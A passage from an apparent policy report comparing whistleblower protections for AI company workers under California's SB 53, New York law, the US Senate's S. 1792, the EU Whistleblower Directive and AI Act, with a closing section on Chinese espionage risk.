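It was also uncertain at first which companies the act covered. In January 2026, the Institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Anthropic had told lawmakers that the bill would govern developers like itself, so public estimates of computing power may have missed some companies. An employee cannot easily check whether the act covers her employer. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether lawmakers should update the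 definitions, but its review does not include the definition of "covered employee". Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to amend the act. A federal law overriding state AI rules could still remove its protections.

### New York's older and broader law

New York's Labor Law section 740 protects workers in every industry who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the Institute, the law also protects contractors, and the danger can be to a single person. The engineer's report about hospital attacks would probably qualify, and the engineer would not need to count victims or show that the model acted alone.

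| Report to a state official | Covered employee in California | Other employee in California | Employee or individual contractor in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke the law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A catastrophic risk, but no law broken | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected |
| A serious danger below SB 53's thresholds, but no law broken | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected |

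Section 740 usually requires a worker to try to tell her employer before she goes to the government, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. It does not protect reports to the press. Its main limitation for AI is that most people who work on frontier models in the United States work in California, not New York.

New York's law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul decided whether to sign it, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as protecting employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation of those protections. Hochul signed the act late that year, according to Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026), but New York ended up relying on section 740 to protect AI workers.

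San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pressed Hochul to make the bill match SB 53. She proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost word for word from California's. The sponsors resisted and kept stronger rules on accountability and liability. Leaving whistleblowers to section 740 probably served those who work in New York better than copying SB 53's clauses would have.

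The RAISE Act will still help whistleblowers indirectly by requiring large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report security and safety incidents. If an employee suspects her company has hidden an incident and reports it, she will be reporting a suspected violation of law, so the federal trade secret immunity can apply.

### The attorney general's appeal

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people with inside knowledge of AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct. They can report anonymously through a secure portal on her office's website. She did not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

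James acted without waiting for the RAISE Act because her office can already use other laws. New York's SHIELD Act requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect personal data, and James can also bring civil cases over hacking and fraud. An employee could therefore report now that her company had left customers' data exposed. The law most relevant to a hidden safety incident might not apply until January, though section 740 would already protect an employee who reported one if the danger was serious enough.

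Legal guidance for companies published by Mondaq predicts that the appeal will lead to more complaints from current and former staff and contractors. It recommends that companies check whether their internal reporting channels work and train managers not to retaliate. If companies follow this advice, the appeal could help employees who never contact the state.

In November James set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws and give technical advice to investigators across her office. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), and late that month it was still hiring lawyers. A specialist unit gives whistleblowers a better chance of reaching someone who understands a test report. But if the report describes a danger and the company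 has broken no law, James has no obvious power to make the company fix it.

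## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would protect AI workers in every state, including contractors, and would cover reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken. California's SB 53 protects only certain staff who make such reports, and New York's law covers few of the people who work on frontier models. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. It had not passed by early December 2026, and it lapses when this Congress ends in January. The bill also has drafting flaws that could cause an employee to lose her claim.

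### Violations, dangers and weak security

S. 1792 protects reports about "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The engineer in the hospital example would fit the second part of this definition well, because her managers responded to the danger with a filter that is easy to bypass. She would not have to meet SB 53's thresholds. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read the danger standard to require a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

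But the wording covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. Suppose the engineer emails her manager an hour after the test, before anyone could have fixed the problem, and he fires her that afternoon for spreading alarm. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond, so she had reported no AI violation. A judge might well reject this argument, but Congress could rule it out by protecting reports of the danger itself.

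The part about federal law covers any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, it would protect an accountant who reported tax fraud at an AI company, because the company was developing AI at the time. The bill also has no size threshold, so it would apply to a bank or a hospital that uses AI. But it leaves out breaches of state law, so if the engineer's company skipped a test it had promised under SB 53, she would have to rely on California's own statute unless the lapse also created a serious danger.

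An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The employee does not have to show that anyone stole anything or broke a law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* describes letters to nine companies and shows Grassley's interest in espionage. Bullock and Arnold read the definition as covering algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. That is less certain than they suggest, because the definition refers to an "artificial system", such as software, and a document explaining a training method is not obviously one.

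### Who may report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It requires a whistleblower to have a reasonable belief, although Luskin describes the test as good faith. Someone who works for an outside evaluator would be only partly protected. Her employer could not punish her for a report, but the developer is not her employer, so it could probably cut off her access to its models.

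Under the bill, an employee can report inside the company to her supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes can investigate or correct the problem. Outside the company, she can report to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It is unclear whether SB 53 covers reports to a member of Congress, which matters because AI has no federal regulator of its own.

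This list could exclude some of the officials best able to understand her results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a centre for advanced AI, which in October 2026 helped write voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But NIST sets standards and is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so an engineer who took her results there might have no protection. She would be protected if she told a member of Congress, even one who knew little about AI. The 2016 trade secret immunity is better designed here because it covers reports to any government official.

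S. 1792 also lacks the phrase in AIR21, the aviation law, that protects an employee who is about to report if her employer knows it. If the engineer tells a colleague that she plans to call a senator, and the company fires her before she does, she may have no claim. The bill does not expressly protect her for consulting a lawyer either.

### Deadlines and proof

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under the same procedure as airline whistleblowers. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

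The bill sets no deadline for complaining to the department, so the aviation procedure's 90-day limit applies. The bill's longer limits, six years from the retaliation or three years from when the employee learned the key facts, apply only to lawsuits, and an employee cannot sue without first complaining to the department. An engineer fired on 1 February would have to complain by early May, and could sue from about the end of October. If she first complained in June, the department would probably reject her complaint as late, and the longer limits for lawsuits would not help her. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as proposing a six-year timeframe for claims, and an employee who relied on that could miss the 90-day deadline by years.

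The bill's time limits on lawsuits are themselves confusing. Read literally, they bar a suit once either the six-year or the three-year limit has passed, but then the separate ten-year maximum would never apply. The drafters probably meant the later of the two dates. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids the larger problem by giving employees 180 days to complain to the department.

An employee who moves her case to court also risks facing a harder burden of proof. S. 1792 applies the aviation law's burdens of proof, including the contributing-factor test, to complaints filed with the Labor Department. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it does not repeat them for lawsuits. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, and courts usually take those words to mean that the employee must show she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. A judge might still apply the easier contributing-factor test,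 but the company's lawyers would argue against it. An employee might therefore hesitate to move her case to a jury even if the department is slow.

### What an employee could win

An employee who won her case would get her job back with her seniority, double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal fees. If an engineer earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years, double back pay would be $1.2 million. But courts usually subtract what an employee earned elsewhere. If a rival hired her after two months at the same salary, she would receive about $100,000 in back pay, and her lost equity could be worth far more.

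No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force an employee into arbitration or mediation before she sought relief. Courts would probably still let her settle her claim once the dispute had begun, because the aviation procedure allows settlements. However, the ban covers "any contract", which read literally might prevent such a settlement.

### Legal dangers and secret documents

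S. 1792 has no clause on trade secrets and protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. This creates a problem for the same reports that existing law neglects.

Suppose the engineer's company has broken no law, and she confidentially gives a Senate committee the test report and the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards. The subject of her disclosure and its recipient both qualify under S. 1792. But the prompts may well be trade secrets, and the 2016 immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. The company could argue that it was free to fire her because she had disclosed trade secrets illegally and her report was therefore not a lawful act. It could also sue her over the disclosure.

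She would have only a weak argument that she did report a violation. S. 1792 calls a failure to respond to a serious danger an "AI violation", but it defines the term for its own purposes and does not forbid companies to ignore dangers.

The ban on waivers gives the engineer a better argument. An employee who discloses a trade secret usually breaks the law only if she has a duty to keep it secret, and the engineer's duty comes largely from her NDA. If the NDA cannot take away her right to make this report, she arguably had no duty to withhold the prompts from the committee. A judge would also be reluctant to hold that Congress protected warnings about legal dangers only when they contained no secrets. But she would have to win this argument after losing her job and while paying a lawyer.

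| Confidential report to a Senate committee, if S. 1792 became law | Could the company fire her for it? | Could it sue her over trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected breach of federal law connected with AI, with secret documents | No | No, because of the 2016 immunity |
| Suspected breach of state law only, with secret documents | S. 1792 would not prevent it, but state law might | No, because of the 2016 immunity |
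| Danger that breaks no law, without secret documents | No | No |
| Danger that breaks no law, with secret documents | Unclear | Possibly |

A careful lawyer would look for a suspected violation to add to the report. A misleading statement to customers would qualify, and so would a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires, because the immunity also covers reports of state-law violations. Without a suspected violation, the engineer could describe the danger and let the committee demand the documents, but her warning would be harder to check and easier to dismiss.

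Employees who report weak security face the same difficulty. To show that an outsider could copy the model weights, an engineer may have to explain how the company stores them and who has access. That description would help a thief, so the company has good reason to keep it secret. Poor security also often breaks no law.

Congress could solve this by extending the 2016 immunity to the dangers and vulnerabilities that S. 1792 describes. Companies would give up little, because the same limits on who may receive a secret would apply.

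### The case for narrow channels

S. 1792 does not protect anyone who goes to the press, a watchdog group or the public. Bullock and Arnold consider this a sensible limit, because a law without one might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors with impunity.

A bill that protected leaks to newspapers would probably also have lost some political support. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, usually oppose heavy regulation of AI, but both reacted favourably to the whistleblower clauses of California's SB 53. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version of S. 1792 while leading an effort to override state AI laws. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that they had seen no substantial resistance from the industry.

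The drawback is that an employee whom officials ignore could not safely go public, as George Galatis did over the Millstone nuclear plant. She could still go to a member of Congress, who could question her company's executives in public without publishing her documents. That partly makes up for not going to the press, if she can find an interested member.

### Contracts, unpaid testers and equity

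Sayidali and colleagues regard S. 1792 as the strongest federal proposal but want three additions. One is a penalty for contracts that silence staff, modelled on the SEC's rule. Without it, a researcher deciding whether to call a senator may know only the terms of her NDA. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require companies to inform staff of their rights, so many would not learn that the contract could no longer stop them from reporting.

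They also want to protect testers whom no company pays. Volunteers and academics find many of the flaws in AI models, but they depend on accounts that the developer can suspend. S. 1792 doesn't cover them because it defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may fairly cut off a tester who breaks its terms of service, so if the bill were extended to unpaid testers, a court would need to decide whether the developer was enforcing its terms or punishing the tester for an inconvenient finding.

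The last addition that Sayidali and colleagues propose is a sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation. OpenAI used equity as leverage over departing staff in 2024. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, which should help a former employee if the company cancels her shares or shuts her out of a tender offer. But a judge might read that wording more narrowly, or decide that the value of a private company's shares is too speculative to award. The added sentence is meant to remove that doubt. It is the easiest of their three proposals to draft, and for someone with $2 million at stake it may be worth more than double back pay.

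The bill also omits some measures that have worked elsewhere. It provides no awards for whistleblowers, creates no office to receive their reports, and does not require officials to keep their names confidential.

### From committee to the defence bill

Grassley's original co-sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. In the House, Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) listed endorsements from six groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI.

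According to the official record of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley could not schedule a vote on it because he chairs a different committee, Judiciary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the health committee and could schedule a vote. More than a year after the bill's introduction, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still showed no action since the referral.

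In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members attach proposals to it that would not get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added protections for contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them. It is unclear whether either chamber adopted the amendment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had still not settled the final defence bill at the beginning of December, and that the most prominent dispute was over restrictions on chip sales to China.

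Grassley also tried in late September to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending in November, but it is not publicly clear who objected or why. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and S. 1792 may have been one of them.

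The other attempt is better documented. On 16 September Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that the open-ended mandate could affect everything from search engines to medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection would be weaker against S. 1792, which defines AI just as loosely but does not require companies to build anything.

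Bipartisan Senate negotiations over a broader AI safety bill had also stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If S. 1792 has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could then correct the deadline and the burden of proof, and the committee that has held the bill since 2025 would have a Democratic chair. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would still need Republican votes. The support of Grassley and other Republicans in 2025 suggests that they could find some. President Trump might veto the bill, since his administration has preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies, though he does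 not appear to have taken a position on it.

### The Great American AI Act

In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, a 269-page discussion draft that includes whistleblower clauses. According to Sayidali and colleagues, both this draft and Grassley's bill use a reasonable-belief standard, protect internal and external reports, and bar contracts that force future disputes into arbitration. They are less enthusiastic about the House draft, which they say follows good practice "to an extent", and they find the same three gaps in it as in Grassley's bill.

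Up to eight House committees would have had to consider the draft as a single bill, so its drafters split it into 11. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bills assigned to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require these companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena does not list whistleblower protection among its provisions, and it is unclear which of the new bills, if any, contain the draft's whistleblower clauses. If none do, Congress could pass the whole package and employees would still depend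 on S. 1792 or state law for protection.

Even without such clauses, the FRONTIER Act would make S. 1792 more useful, because hiding a safety incident would become a breach of federal law that employees could report.

### What pre-emption would do to state protections

The Great American AI Act would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the override would apply to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights.

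New York's employees would probably lose little from pre-emption, because section 740 is a general employment law. California's employees could lose more. Their general whistleblower statute would probably survive too, but pre-emption would remove the duties in SB 53, whose breaches AI workers can now report under that statute. SB 53's separate protection for warnings of catastrophic risk is more likely to be pre-empted, because it is part of a law about frontier developers. California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development, and a court might agree.

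Pre-emption could also weaken the federal trade secret immunity, which covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law. SB 53 makes it a violation for a company to ignore its published safety framework, so an employee who suspects her company has done so can now give secret documents to a state official in confidence. If Congress removed that requirement without replacing it, the same documents might show a danger but no violation, and the immunity would not apply.

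A draft federal bill from Anthropic raised similar questions in October 2026, after Politico obtained a copy. Lau and colleagues report that the bill would require registered outside evaluators to assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours, and would override some state laws, including SB 53. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast covering AI risk, objected that the bill would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents.

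The draft's effect on SB 53's whistleblower clauses is unclear. If it cancelled them, Anthropic's safety staff would lose a protection that the company had praised to California lawmakers a year earlier. Evaluators with a legal duty to report would partly make up for this loss, since a developer could hardly use an NDA to silence them. But their duty would cover only imminent risks, and an evaluator might never learn of a test that managers had skipped.

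After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the pre-emption language. By the end of November, Trahan was also narrowing the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal rules, possibly without Obernolte's support. Under that version, California could probably keep the parts of SB 53 that go further than federal law, such as the anonymous internal channel and the right to an early court order. S. 1792 contains no pre-emption clause, so if Congress passed it alone, an employee in California could combine its broader range of subjects and double back pay with whatever state law already gave her.

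## The European Union: reporting that overrides trade secrecy

An employee in the European Union may give a trade secret to a regulator, and sometimes to the press, if she has good grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. Her employer cannot lawfully punish her or win damages for the disclosure. Since August 2026 this protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It goes further than American law in several ways, but it does not cover most people who build frontier models, because they work in California.

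### How the directive came to cover AI

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each of the 27 member states must write into its own law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety, nuclear safety and data protection. AI is not one of them, but Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act. In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Article 87, so the protection began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

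Gaps in national law could still leave an employee unprotected. She generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, only the national statute that implements it. If her country's statute lists the fields it covers and the AI Act has not been added, her employer could argue that she has no protection. Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the directive for AI workers, expected some countries to be late in adding it. Her lawyer could reduce the risk by showing that her report also concerns a field already on the list, such as product safety or the security of information systems.

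### Who is covered

The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It gives the same protection to colleagues who help with a report and to colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of it.

The EU directive protects outside evaluators better than the American laws and bills do. An evaluator's employee who discovers that a developer has concealed a serious incident can report it, because the directive covers reports about companies she deals with through her work as well as her own employer. The protection extends to the organisation she works for. The directive counts early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation, so the developer could not lawfully cancel the evaluator's contract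 in revenge, whereas it probably could under the US Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

An employee who goes to court only has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The American contributing-factor test requires her to prove that the report contributed to the harm. No contract can waive the directive's rights, so an NDA or a lifetime non-disparagement clause could not stop a protected report.

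### From the manager to the newspaper

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what they are doing about it. Whistleblowers can instead go straight to a public authority, which has the same deadlines but can take six months to give that update if it has good reason.

She can also go public, on stricter conditions. She may do so if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. The directive's text requires that report even if she has already reported internally, although Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough. She can go public without first reporting to the company or an authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or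 that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

Suppose the engineer in the hospital example works in Paris. On 1 September she tells the authority that her company has released the model with a filter that is easy to get around. If the authority has done nothing by early December and has no good reason for needing longer, she can take the story to a newspaper. If she learned that criminals were about to use the model against a hospital, she would not have to wait. Koivula and Koch report that member states have written the option of going to the press into their laws differently, often as a last resort. The American laws and bills on AI have no such option.

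### What happens to the trade secret

Under Article 21(7) of the directive, someone who reports or goes public as the directive allows is not liable for disclosing trade secrets, breaking confidentiality, infringing copyright or defaming anyone. If sued, she can ask the court to dismiss the case if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The same paragraph makes her disclosure lawful under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943), the EU's counterpart to the American trade secret statute. American immunity, by contrast, covers only confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, and may not block a suit for breach of contract.

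The condition of necessity limits how much she can reveal, and the limit depends on who receives the information. An authority may need the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards. Newspaper readers need to know only that the model is dangerous and that managers released it anyway. Publishing the prompts would help attackers, so she would struggle to justify it.

The directive also protects the employee when she obtains the material, unless she commits a "self-standing criminal offence" to get it. She would normally be protected if she saved a test report against company policy, but not if she hacked into a colleague's account. American judges have had to work out this distinction case by case. The directive does not change the rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality, and it requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. An authority that receives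 a trade secret may use it only as needed to follow up on the report.

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive contains an older, separate exception. It defeats a trade secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct need not be illegal, so the exception might help an employee who exposes a danger that breaks no rule. But unlike protection under the Whistleblower Directive, the exception depends on her purpose, and it only blocks the lawsuit, so her employer could still fire her.

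### Which dangers break a rule

The Whistleblower Directive protects reports of legal breaches, but not reports of dangers that break no law. This gap is smaller than it would be in the United States because the AI Act imposes broad duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. They must report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

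So the conduct the engineer warned about, though it broke no American law, would probably be a breach in Europe, because her company had to address the risk of cyberattacks and knowingly relied on a weak filter. An employee could also report that the company guards its model weights badly, which is Koivula and Koch's example. The directive covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

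Protection is less certain when a company has not released a model. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. If managers plan to release a dangerous model next week, an engineer can report a likely breach. If they plan to use it only internally, to speed up their own research, Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether she would be protected. Some of the gravest risks may arise during such internal use.

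Member states may go further than the directive. Ireland's statute, for example, also protects reports of dangers to anyone's health or safety, whether or not a rule has been broken. An engineer in Dublin could rely on that protection even if the AI Act did not apply.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of these models, or of an AI system that the office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the channel accepts reports of suspected breaches of the act's rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and of harmful practices that could affect health, safety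 or fundamental rights.

The whistleblower can write in any EU language and attach documents. She receives a secure inbox where she can follow her case and answer officials' questions without giving her name. This makes an anonymous report much more useful, though a document that few people have seen could still identify her. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the timetable: confirmation within seven working days, a decision within 14 on whether the AI Office can handle the case, and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

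An engineer has to choose the right form. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two other channels, one for general complaints and one for companies that build on another provider's model. Neither is anonymous, and the general one does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. If she used it to report a breach of those duties, she would have to give her name and her complaint would be rejected.

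For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation. That protection began on 2 August 2026. Because the directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities, an employee no longer has to go through her own government first. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use.

The AI Office can act on the reports it receives, which California's attorney general often cannot. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model safety, security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But its capacity is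 modest, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### An engineer in San Francisco

American developers must obey the AI Act for the models they offer in Europe, so their staff in California may well know of breaches. Their protection under the directive depends on their contract and where they work. Koivula and Koch interpret the rule as follows, though courts have yet to test it for AI.

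| Where she works | Contract | Protected by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | French | Yes |
| Paris | American | Yes |
| San Francisco | French | Yes |
| San Francisco | Californian | No |

The last row describes most people who work on frontier models. An engineer in this position can still use the AI Office's tool, and the office can still investigate, but anonymity is her only real defence. If her employer identified her, SB 53 would probably not help, because the AI Office is not among the recipients it lists. The American trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials either, so the company could sue her in the United States for a disclosure that would be lawful in France. Karl Koch, quoted in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, compares this to American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but can do little to protect the people who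 send them.

A colleague in a European office may be better placed to report. If she learns of the breach through her own work, the directive protects her even if the breach happened in California. Developers could make such reports rarer by sharing less with their European staff.

### How member states have applied the directive

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass their laws, and only four did so in time, according to Nowers (2026) in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. Insurance Journal reported that the EU's Court of Justice fined five of the others in March 2025: Germany €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, and Luxembourg and Estonia up to €500,000 each. Germany had blamed its 2021 election, among other things. The court replied that a state cannot use its domestic circumstances as an excuse (eucrim, *ECJ Ordered Several Member States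 to Financial Penalties for Failing to Transpose*).

All 27 countries now have a whistleblower protection law, but EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considers none of them fully compliant. The Commission reviewed the laws in 2024 and, according to JD Supra, wanted improvements in the range of breaches covered, the conditions for protection, the penalties and the exemptions from liability. Those exemptions protect an employee who discloses a trade secret, so she should check her own country's wording before relying on the directive's. By April 2026 the Commission had taken no country to court over the content of its law.

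*Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) scored the national laws against 20 standards. The average was 14.2, and every country scored between 10 and 18. Nowers reports that the laws did well on who is covered and on banning gag clauses, but badly on what whistleblowers can win. Half of the assessments found that compensation fell short of their full losses. The laws scored lowest, at 14.8%, on protecting people who report problems as part of their job. This should worry safety testers at AI companies, whose job is to write such reports.

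Whistleblowers also get less protection in practice than the law's text provides. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that many national laws copy the reversed burden of proof without making employers meet it. Maximum penalties vary widely, and authorities rarely impose any. Nowers also describes interviews with 16 whistleblowers in six countries, which suggest that employers often try to discredit the person before they investigate the report. The group is too small to show how common this is, but the employers' behavior fits the pattern in the American cases.

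The directive required the Commission to publish a fuller evaluation by December 2025, but the Commission was still consulting the public in April 2026, and Nowers expected the result by the end of the year. *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, warns that limiting protection to certain areas of EU law may discourage people from reporting. An evaluation could lead to a broader directive. But the EU is also trying to cut red tape, and campaigners fear that lawmakers would weaken the directive if they reopened it. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* argues that governments should fix their own laws instead.

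### What companies object to

Employers have publicly complained more about paperwork than about lost secrets. *EU*, by the employers' association HR Policy Global, describes the difficulty of complying with national laws that differ. A developer with offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich has to follow three versions of the same rules, so a more uniform law would help its staff as much as its lawyers.

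A developer would have better reason to object to public disclosure. A court judges whether a disclosure was necessary only after it has happened, when every competitor can already read it. An honest engineer could reasonably but mistakenly believe that she had to publish a detail, and the directive makes the company bear the loss. A company can reduce this risk by answering internal reports within three months, and the authorities can reduce it further by acting on the reports they receive, since most employees would then have no right to go to the press.

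## China: fear of espionage and employees who report weak security

American officials accuse China of stealing from AI developers, and many people in the industry think theft gets easier as more people learn a developer's secrets. This is a reason to keep reports of danger inside the company. But a developer that guards its models badly also helps China, and its employees are usually the first to notice weak security. In 2024 OpenAI fired a researcher who had warned its board about foreign espionage, though the company denies that the warning was the reason. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would protect employees who give such warnings. Another bill would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips.

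### How a leak could erase a lead

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but a thief only has to copy the weights. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies that stealing weights is less like taking a blueprint than like taking the finished product (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). A design idea can be even easier to take, because an employee can memorise it. If a team needed a year of failed experiments to find a better training method, a competitor who hears the method described in conversation saves most of that year.

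Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, is 90% sure that Chinese spies work at both companies and could take any American advance when they want it, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. That figure is only his own estimate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

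A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 50 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is 63%. To limit this risk, OpenAI reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive work on algorithms and new products, as Wilkins describes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

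Disclosure rules may also apply to American developers but not to their Chinese competitors. If California makes an American developer publish its safety plans, Chinese developers can read them, and those that do no business in California don't have to publish their own.

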